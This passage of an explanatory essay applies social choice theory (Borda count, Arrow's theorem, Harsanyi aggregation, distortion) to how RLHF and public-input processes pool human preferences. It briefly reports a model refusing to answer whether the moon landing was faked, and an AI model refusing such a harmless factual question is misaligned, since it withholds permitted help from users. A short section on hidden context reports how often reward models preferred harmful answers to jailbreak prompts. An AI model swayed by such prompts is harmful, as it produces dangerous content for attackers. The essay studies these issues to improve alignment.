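| After discussion | 31 to 69 | R | 82, 169, 49 | R |

If the town uses clicks, angry posts win under both rules, and if it uses the rankings after discussion, reporting wins under both. If it uses the survey, the result depends on the rule. Angry posts would give 51 residents their first choice and 49 their last, while reporting would give 49 their first choice and 51 their second. People who mind leaving nearly half the town with its worst option have a reason to prefer the Borda count, though those who think 51 people should outvote 49 have a reason to reject it.

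Engineers can choose a rule for combining preferences without noticing. The usual way of training a reward model on many people's comparisons works like a Borda count, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026).

### Arrow's theorem

Nobody in the survey ranks friends' posts first, but including them on the list changes which option wins the Borda count. If the town removes them, angry posts beat reporting by 51 points to 49.

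The designers could also change the result by relabelling the options. Suppose they split friends' posts into photos, videos, jokes and birthdays, and residents rank these four next to each other where friends' posts used to be. There are now six options, so a first place earns 5 points. In the rankings based on clicks, angry posts get 81 × 5 = 405 points and reporting gets 81 × 4 + 19 × 5 = 419, so reporting wins even though 81 of the 100 residents still click on angry posts more than on reporting.

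Majority voting avoids this problem because it compares two options at a time. But it can fail to produce a winner, as with these three voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | R | F |
| Ben | R | F | A |
| Cem | F | A | R |

Ana and Cem prefer A to R, Ana and Ben prefer R to F, and Ben and Cem prefer F to A. Each option loses to one other by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

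In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based on rankings has some flaw of this kind. He considered five conditions:

- **Any rankings.** The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- **A consistent result.** It produces a complete and transitive ranking for the group.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence.** The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
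- **No dictator.** There is no person whose preferences the group always adopts, whatever everyone else wants.

No rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters greater than one. Majority voting fails to give a consistent result, and the Borda count violates independence. One standard proof shows that if a set of voters can impose its order on one pair of options, the other conditions let it impose its order on every pair. It then shows that some smaller set has the same power, and repeats this step until only one voter is left.

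Group decisions can still go well despite the theorem. Its first condition requires the rule to cope with every possible set of rankings, and the town's rankings are unusually easy. The options can be placed on a line from A through R to F so that each resident likes options less the further they are from their favourite. When everyone's preferences have this shape, majority voting never produces a cycle. Problems may be common in other settings. An and Du describe work by Caiata and colleagues suggesting that well-known rules for choosing several winners may often violate desirable conditions when preferences are realistic.

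People can also gain by misreporting their rankings. In the survey, reporting wins the Borda count by 149 to 102. If the 51 supporters of angry posts pretend to like reporting least, the totals become 102 for angry posts, 100 for friends' posts and 98 for reporting, so their favourite wins. A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that when at least three options can win, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting under any rule that doesn't involve chance or let one person dictate the result.

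### Adding up how much people care

Rankings don't show how strongly people feel. Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem uses more information. It requires a utility function for each person, which can be worked out from the risks that person would accept. Suppose a resident likes angry posts most and friends' posts least, and we assign them utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between getting reporting for certain and a coin flip between angry posts and friends' posts, reporting has a utility of 0.5.

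Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain how alignment researchers apply the theorem to an AI system that serves many people. It assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that the system's do too, and that everyone agrees about the probabilities. It also assumes unanimity, so if everyone prefers one gamble to another, the system does as well. The system's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

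U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

To see why, suppose the system is also indifferent between two outcomes whenever every resident is. Its utility for an outcome then depends only on the residents' utilities. A coin flip between two outcomes gives each resident the average of her utilities for them, and it must also give the system the average of its own two utilities. The only functions of the residents' utilities that satisfy this are weighted sums, possibly with a constant added.

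Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility should get. He argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which member of society she would be should assume she was equally likely to be any of them. But equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utilities are measured in the same unit, and a person's choices don't reveal the scale of her utilities.

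In the survey, suppose reporting has a utility of 0.5 for each of the 51 residents who like angry posts best. If the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, angry posts total 51 and reporting totals 49 + 51 × 0.5 = 74.5, so reporting wins. If the gap matters three times as much to the 51 as to the other 49, the totals are 153 and 125.5, and angry posts win. Every resident would give the same rankings and make the same choices in both cases.

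Clicks don't provide the missing unit either. Under noisy rationality, the same clicks imply a preference ten times as strong if β, the assumed reliability of a person's choices, is 0.1 instead of 1. A resident who clicks a lot may care a lot, or may just have more free time. Comparisons between chatbot answers have the same weakness. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that they don't record how strong a preference is.

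We do compare the strength of different people's preferences in everyday life. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, one person finds wearing a mask inconvenient, and another would become severely ill if the first person didn't wear it. Almost anyone would give the illness more weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such comparisons but argue that each needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide. They also object that some people have no utility function to add, because they can't rank their options at all. The person choosing between political freedom and material security may be one of them.

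### Correct each person, or correct the total?

The order in which the town corrects mistakes and combines preferences can change the winner, even with the same facts about the same people. Suppose the town lets each resident reconsider before it counts. Of the 51 who ranked angry posts first, 20 change their minds, and reporting wins by 69 to 31. Now suppose the town counts first and finds a majority for angry posts. It then asks whether a typical member of that majority would still hold this view after discussion. Since 31 of the 51 would, the town keeps angry posts.

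With some rules, the town can correct people's errors before or after combining their preferences and get the same result. If it averages ratings out of 10 and concludes that everyone overrates angry posts by 2 points, it can subtract 2 from each rating or from the average. The order matters when the correction differs between people and the rule counts votes, because the total doesn't show which residents were mistaken. Correcting people first keeps that information and lets each of them object to the correction. But it takes more work, and it doesn't protect against an error model that is wrong about everyone in the same way, because a shared error won't cancel out when the town adds up the results.

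Some problems appear only after pooling. Recall the resident whose conclusions depended on which of three books she read last. Suppose three residents read the books in different orders and end up in the three different places:

| Claim | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town was right to remove betting adverts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| It would be wrong to remove angry posts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
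| What is right for one is right for the other | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each resident is consistent, but a majority accepts each of three claims that can't all be true. More reflection by any one resident wouldn't have revealed this, because none of them has made a mistake in logic. Someone has to drop one of the claims after the vote, even though a majority supports it. So a town may have to correct both residents' answers before the vote and the combined result afterwards, and whoever corrects the result has a lot of power.

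### Should the wish to hurt someone count?

Suppose the feed could carry posts that mock one family in town. Sixty residents would enjoy them, each gaining 1 unit of utility, and the four members of the family would each lose 10. Even if these units are comparable between people, a system that adds up utilities would show the posts, because the total is 60 − 40 = 20.

Harsanyi would have left the sixty units out. He based his utilitarianism on goodwill towards other people, and argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. He thought a malicious person remains a member of the moral community except for the hostile part of his personality, so only his other preferences count.

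In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin compared two ways of excluding objectionable preferences from collective decisions. A society can filter the results, as a bill of rights does when it blocks something a majority voted for, or it can filter the preferences before counting them. Goodin defended filtering preferences, arguing that we count people's preferences because we respect people, and that this respect gives us no reason to count a wish to degrade someone.

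The two filters can lead to different outcomes. Suppose three of the 51 residents who rank angry posts first do so only because such posts sometimes mock the family. If a rule bans mockery from the feed but leaves the votes unchanged, angry posts still win 51 to 49. If the town ignores those three residents' preferences, reporting wins 49 to 48. But the three then have no say at all, and Harsanyi wanted to exclude only the malicious part of a person's preferences. To count the rest, the town would have to work out how the three would rank the posts without their malice.

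To apply either man's proposal, a town also needs to know people's motives, which clicks and rankings don't show. A resident who wants to see the mayor attacked may hate him, or may think he has stolen public money. Even when there is good evidence of motive, people disagree about which motives are hostile. Envy is on Harsanyi's list, but a poor resident who resents a rich neighbour's tax break may have a fair complaint. If the designers mistake her complaint for envy, they will exclude the preference of someone the filter was meant to protect.

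Ignoring hostile preferences can override what everyone wants. Suppose two feuding shopkeepers each gain 1 unit if a feed shows their own adverts and 2 units if it hides their rival's. Both want the feed to hide both sets of adverts, because each then gets 2 units, compared with 1 if it shows both. If the designers leave spite out of the calculation, showing both scores higher. That may well be the better policy, but the designers can't say they chose it by following the shopkeepers' preferences.

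I would still rather have the filter than a feed that mocks the family, as most people probably would.

### Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, asked a group of Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The 1,002 participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers had screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

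Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or offensive statements, along with requests that rules alone couldn't fulfil, such as for the AI to report illegal activity, leaving 275 statements. In Goodin's terms, the moderators filtered some preferences before the count.

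Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

Group-aware consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose participants fall into two groups, and the larger contains 80% of them. A statement supported by 90% of the large group and 40% of the small group has 80% support overall, but scores only 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4). A statement with 65% support in both groups scores 0.42 (0.65 × 0.65) and ranks higher. The formula protects a minority from being outvoted, provided that the minority is large and distinct enough for the software to identify it as a group. With only two groups, many smaller minorities are not protected.

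The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public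 model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models. On a second rating, the models differed by 22 Elo points, which means one would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this rating "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which model did better, but the difference is small either way.

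Because Huang and colleagues kept everything else in training the same, their experiment is good evidence that a publicly written constitution can change a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public wanted, because they had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution and gave no rule for resolving conflicts between principles.

Participants mostly agreed with one another. The researchers measured division on each statement as 1 minus the difference between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, which a statement would get if 80% agreed, 5% disagreed and the rest passed. But people can agree on a short statement and mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described in their own words how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%,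 and most other values were each below 25%. Some of those who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included.

The answers averaged only 40 words, so a person who left out a value hadn't necessarily rejected it. The two human coders also agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). Still, some disagreements between respondents were explicit, with some asking for guardrails on what the AI may say and others asking for none. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, also found substantial variation among 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries.

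### OpenAI compares its rules with a crowd's rankings

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to judge chatbot answers instead of general rules. The participants lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

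OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure depends partly on how the language model interpreted the Spec. For example, the Spec's instruction to generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could support several different rankings. The model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, so it may have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

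Researchers and language models then looked for changes to the Spec that would better fit the participants' views, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI revised its guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Its announcement of changes to the Spec also doesn't show that a model behaved differently because of them.

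OpenAI combined participants' preferences first and corrected the result afterwards. It had a reasonable argument for reviewing the result. Participants judged one answer to one user at a time, and a political message that looks harmless in a single conversation could be dangerous if a chatbot tailored it to millions of people. But the review also let OpenAI reject a popular proposal for its own reasons. Outsiders could more easily tell whether a proposal was rejected for safety or for the company's own reasons if OpenAI published each rejected proposal with its level of support and the reason for rejecting it.

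The same participants also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 for something the chatbot should avoid to 10 for something it should do, and could write their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these criteria and ratings into a public dataset covering 986 requests. The dataset preserves conflicts that a ranking would hide. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless asked, and another is to include the Islamic context.

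To score an answer, they add up a contribution from each criterion that it meets:

Contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^¼

The researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8. Participants who write their own criterion are the only ones who rate it, so a rating of 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10. One enthusiastic person can therefore outweigh 16 people who mildly agree. A criterion that half the raters score at 8 and half at −8 averages 0, the same as one that nobody cares about. One person's 10 may also be another's 5, so the ratings don't provide the common unit of preference strength that Harsanyi's sum requires.

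For each request, a shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

They tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the requests, with 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking. So they predict what the crowd prefers on average fairly well, but predict any one person's preferences poorly.

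### Agreeing on rules for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think combining preferences is the wrong goal. They propose that the people an AI system affects negotiate norms suited to its role, and that the system follow those norms. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user but refuse to harm others. Different systems could follow different norms, so humanity wouldn't need a single ranking of everything.

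They argue that this is more practical. A system can learn a limited set of rules more easily than it can work out and weigh billions of people's preferences. No company has much incentive to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially, but companies and users with different interests can all gain from rules that prevent conflict. People who disagree about what matters most may still accept the same restrictions. Norms can also protect people whom a vote would ignore. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, norms could still give the copyright holders a veto.

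Residents of the town who disagree about angry posts might still agree that the feed should never publish anyone's home address, should label paid posts, and should show corrections to everyone who saw the original mistake. These rules would protect the mocked family better than a vote would, especially if the family could veto posts about its private life.

But the town would still have to choose between angry posts and reporting. If angry posts are the current setting and any change requires everyone's agreement, the 31 residents who still prefer them after discussion can block the other 69 by refusing to negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a stricter standard, which allows only norms that nobody could reasonably reject. That might remove the veto, but somebody would have to decide whether the 31 residents' refusal was reasonable.

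Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect that people will sometimes fail to agree, and suggest that a system could then follow the norms people would hypothetically agree to. This has the same problem as imagined reflection, since the answer may depend on who does the imagining and what starting position they assume. They also suggest, more helpfully here, that people who disagree can each use their own system when it has little effect on outsiders. If every resident had her own feed, most of the dispute would disappear, and the town would need common rules mainly for posts that affect other people.

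Negotiating norms doesn't always avoid aggregation either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Collective Constitutional AI as a step toward their approach, because its participants judged principles rather than individual answers. But the participants never bargained with one another. Instead, Huang and colleagues chose the principles with a formula that multiplied two groups' levels of support, and a different formula could have produced a different constitution.

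## What does training on pooled human feedback do with disagreement?

Most AI companies never hold a vote on how a chatbot should behave. They train one model on many people's judgements of its answers, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. A language model that has already learned from text and sample answers writes several answers to the same request.
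2. Annotators compare pairs of these answers and pick the better one in each pair. The developer pools their choices.
3. The developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to predict the annotators' choices.
4. The developer trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula:

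P(an annotator prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

This is the noisy-rationality formula with only two options. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible.

The formula gives each answer a single score that applies to everyone. If half the annotators love an answer and half hate it, the formula treats their disagreement as random error around a single opinion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user. In their analysis, the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that does not train a separate reward model.

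The fourth step can exaggerate small differences. With the usual penalty, the ideal result of training is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × r)

A larger k means a weaker penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.2, which corresponds to 55% of annotators preferring the first. If k is 20, the trained model gives the first answer 98% of the time.

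### Why the scores follow the Borda count

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons on a single request, with both answers in each pair drawn at random from the same pool. It also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score.

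At the best fit, nudging the score of an answer x up or down can't improve the predictions. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

average over y of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))) = average over y of the share of annotators who prefer x to y

The left side is the model's predicted win rate for x against a random rival, and the right side is x's actual win rate. A voter gives x one Borda point for each answer she ranks below it, so the actual win rate is the Borda count on a different scale. If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, the left side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every answer. An answer with a higher actual win rate must therefore have a higher score.

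Suppose the town runs its survey as pairwise comparisons, and residents always answer according to their rankings. Angry posts beat both reporting and friends' posts by 51% to 49%, so their average win rate is 51%. Reporting wins 49% of comparisons against angry posts and 100% against friends' posts, for an average of 74.5%. The best-fitting scores are about 0.7 for reporting, 0 for angry posts and −0.8 for friends' posts.

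With these scores, the reward model predicts that 67% of residents prefer reporting to angry posts, but only 49% do. No three scores can match all three percentages, because reporting would have to score far above friends' posts while angry posts scored about the same as both.

Borda counts favour answers that are acceptable against many rivals over answers that a narrow majority prefers. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. A distinctive answer that some people love and others hate can lose to one everybody finds tolerable.

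Real training does not meet the proof's conditions. Annotators see only a few answers to each request, and one reward model scores the answers to every request, so changing one score changes others. Developers may also choose pairs differently from the way the proof assumes. Gölz and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, and they warn that its ranking may be sensitive to which models it pairs.

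Some developers also take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training and discard the minority's choices as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the town's survey, angry posts win two contests, reporting wins one and friends' posts win none. Angry posts therefore rank first, although reporting ranks first when developers train on the same comparisons without taking a majority vote.

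### Adding a worse copy of an option

Adding a near-copy of an option can change the Borda winner, as can splitting friends' posts into several kinds. Suppose the town adds a slightly worse version of angry posts (A′), so every resident ranks it just below the original.

| Option | Borda points before | Borda points after |
|---|---|---|
| Angry posts (A) | 102 | 202 |
| Worse copy (A′) | – | 102 |
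| Local reporting (R) | 149 | 198 |
| Friends' posts (F) | 49 | 98 |

Angry posts gain 100 points because all 100 residents rank them above the copy, while reporting gains only 49. Angry posts now win, though no resident has changed how they rank the original options.

The result flips this easily only because everyone agrees that the copy is worse. If residents were evenly split between the two versions, reporting would still win by 198 to 152, and reversing the result would take 49 versions of angry posts. But language models can easily produce dozens of paraphrases of the same answer. How many of them end up in the training data depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the answers, and has little to do with what people want.

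Exact duplicates are simple to remove, but near-copies are harder. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, which gives less weight to answers that are similar to others. If angry posts and their copy each count as half an option, reporting ranks first again. The developer then has to decide which answers are similar. Two pieces of medical advice may differ by only the word "not", and a measure based on wording could treat them as copies.

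### What the reward model isn't told

An annotator's choice may depend on facts about her that the reward model never receives. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context. In its example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

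Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But responses that mention it lose 80% of their comparisons with responses that don't, so the reward model scores them lower. If the reward model were given each user's income, it could learn to score them higher for the users who want the grant.

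Hidden context also includes whether the annotator is tired and how she interprets the instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training still ranks answers by average utility if these influences add random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. Without that condition, training can get the ranking wrong, even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons alone. Because training follows the Borda count, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, as residents could in the town's survey.

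Researchers tested how hidden context affects real reward models, using a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, without recording which instruction the annotators had followed. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

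| Reward model | Jailbreaks where it preferred the harmful answer | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the researchers' remedy, which predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that people judged the answer by different standards. In one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two datasets were pooled. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that something is missing from the data, though it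 wouldn't show what is missing.

Ranking each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution reduced the jailbreak rate, but predicting a distribution didn't reduce it by itself. This ranking penalises answers that score terribly by some standard. That makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but it could also penalise a frank answer about contraception that most people want and a few find offensive. The test measured which answers the reward models preferred, and the researchers didn't train chatbots with those models to see how the chatbots would behave.

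### When annotators mostly agree

A defender of RLHF can reply that annotators agree on many tasks. If someone asks a chatbot to fix a formula in a spreadsheet, nearly everyone wants the formula to work. Most disagreement between annotators will then come from mistakes, and pooling their choices helps cancel these out. The Borda count, the Copeland rule and average utility would all put the same answer first. Halpern and colleagues accept that RLHF has succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

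This agreement is a good reason not to assume that pooling always misrepresents people's preferences, but it varies across requests. When OpenAI compared its rules with a crowd's rankings, most disagreements were about sensitive subjects such as politics. A high average can hide these disagreements. Agreement between annotators also doesn't show that a choice is good for everyone. In the grant example, 80% of users agree on a choice that leaves low-income students much worse off.

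### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage with a quantity called distortion:

distortion = highest average utility that any permitted model could provide / average utility that the trained model provides

Distortion measures how much utility training could lose in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that training loses nothing, and 2 means that users could get half the utility that was possible. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β describes how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. If someone picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

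Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 19 of every 100 users get a utility of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer. The other 81 get nothing from a and 0.1 from every other answer. With β at 4.6, the 19 pick a 99% of the time and the 81 pick it about 39% of the time, so a wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also win about half of theirs, so every answer looks equally good in the pooled data, although a gives the average user 0.19 and the others give 0.08. If there are many answers, a developer who can only guess among them will probably miss a.

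Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 4.6, D is about 2.34. The table compares this with what two training methods can guarantee.

| Method | No penalty for changing the model | With a limit on how far the model can change |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | 2.34 | 2.34 |
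| Nash learning from human feedback | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 (D²) | Can grow exponentially with β |

If the developer chooses the two answers in a pair in a correlated way, RLHF has no upper limit at all.

All these guarantees get worse as people more reliably choose the answer they prefer, because their slips contain information about how much they care. The weaker someone's preference, the more often they pick the answer they like less. If nobody ever slips, a comparison shows only which answer a person prefers, not how strongly.

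The exponential result for RLHF comes from a constructed case with three answers. Most users like c best, get a little from a and nothing from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Annotators mostly compare a or b with c, and c nearly always wins. The minority gives b slightly more wins against c than a gets, so the reward model scores b above a. RLHF also limits how far training can move the language model from the original. If the original almost never writes c, training can effectively choose only between a and b, and it picks b, which only the minority likes.

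This failure happens only when the answers that annotators compare differ greatly from those the model normally writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, so the result is a reason to check the comparison data rather than an estimate of how much user welfare current chatbots lose.

Nash learning, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, avoids this failure by using the comparisons directly instead of scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. If one answer beats every other, the model always gives that answer. When preferences form a cycle, as with Ana, Ben and Cem, the model gives each of the three options a third of the time. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the result, though near-copies can.

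Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF, but it can do worse for some populations. If the town's residents always choose the post they prefer, Nash learning picks angry posts, which beat both alternatives by 51 to 49, while RLHF picks reporting. As the earlier sum showed, reporting gives the town more total utility if it is worth half as much as angry posts to the 51 residents who like angry posts best, and if the gap between best and worst is the same for everyone.

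If residents mistakenly picked the option they like less as often as β = 4.6 implies, Nash learning would also choose reporting. The 51 who prefer the other option have a weaker preference than the 49 who prefer reporting, so they would make this mistake more often, and reporting would win about 53% of the comparisons.

Both results assume that everyone's utilities are measured in the same unit, which choices alone cannot establish. The distortion bounds assume this too, and also that everyone is equally reliable. If some annotators are careless, a method that treats their mistakes as indifference will give their preferences too little weight.

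### When a reward model overrules everyone

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, a fully flexible reward model always scores the preferred answer higher. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model that scores answers by adding up weighted features can fail to do this. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how with a small example. The table uses one set of numbers that fits the example.

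| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to every annotator (0.5 × feature 1 + feature 2) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone ranks answer a first, c second and b last. The developer limits the overall size of the reward model's two weights, so the model can't make every gap in scores large. Answer a differs greatly from the other two, but only on the first feature. The model therefore fits best when nearly all the weight is on that feature, which makes it score c below b even though everyone prefers c.

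The example needs an explicit limit on the weights because its annotators all agree. When annotators disagree, the disputed comparisons limit the weights in a similar way, because a large gap between two scores poorly fits the choices of annotators who preferred the lower-scoring option.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with two more flexible kinds of reward model: polynomials of any fixed degree, and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They conjecture that it can also occur with larger networks, including those with the design that chatbots use. The proofs rely on carefully placed answers, so they show that the failure is possible but not how often it happens.

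The researchers had more success changing the data. If the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers equally, and all the differences are the same size, a simple weighted reward model never overrules a unanimous preference, provided at least two annotators want different things. Equal coverage alone isn't enough. Developers can rescale the differences to the same size, but they may have to reweight their comparisons or collect new ones to get equal coverage.

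Even with such ideal data, the fitted scores can go against a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. In some cases, a rule that always followed the majority would switch completely from one group's preferences to another's when the first group's share fell from 51% to 49%, and a developer might prefer a compromise.

Unanimity can matter even if thousands of annotators never all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind methods that judge answers by a few written principles, and they treat each principle as a voter. A reward model that violates unanimity could then prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another, which no one designing the system would want.

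### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Developers could start by asking each annotator more questions. If a pool splits evenly between two answers, one comparison per person can't show whether everyone is indifferent or half strongly favour each side. If each person answered twice, indifferent people would often contradict themselves and committed people rarely would. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population. The time someone takes to answer may also indicate how much they care. Asking more questions costs more, and the developer has to keep track of which answers came from the same person.

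Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, go further and propose that developers estimate each person's preferences separately, then combine them using an openly chosen rule. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, which lets them summarise everything a model does as a single list of numbers. Each person's welfare is then a weighted sum of those numbers. A developer can maximise total welfare while limiting how much any individual or group may lose. Such a limit could have protected the family in the mocking-posts example, however many residents enjoyed the posts.

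They also show how to remove the incentive to lie. In a random dictatorship, the system picks one person at random and does what she wants. Her report matters only if the system picks her, so she has no reason to lie about what she wants. But this rule ignores how strongly people feel, and it never chooses a compromise that is everybody's second choice.

Maximising total welfare is difficult because, as noted earlier, choices don't reveal the scale of a person's utilities. Without some rescaling, a decisive annotator would have more influence than a hesitant one who cares just as much.

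Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each group of annotators with similar backgrounds or preferences. A chatbot could then show several answers side by side, draft a statement that combines them, use the model that best matches the user, or pick a model at random. Somebody has to define the groups, and each reward model learns from less data. Showing several answers lets the user choose, but that doesn't help when the system must act, as the town's feed must. Random choice preserves variety across many conversations, but any one user may get an answer that suits somebody else.

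Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single model that takes account of each user's groups, which can overlap (a user might be both a student and a parent). They prove that, with enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning provides for the population as a whole. The guarantee is stronger for a group whose members share a favourite answer.

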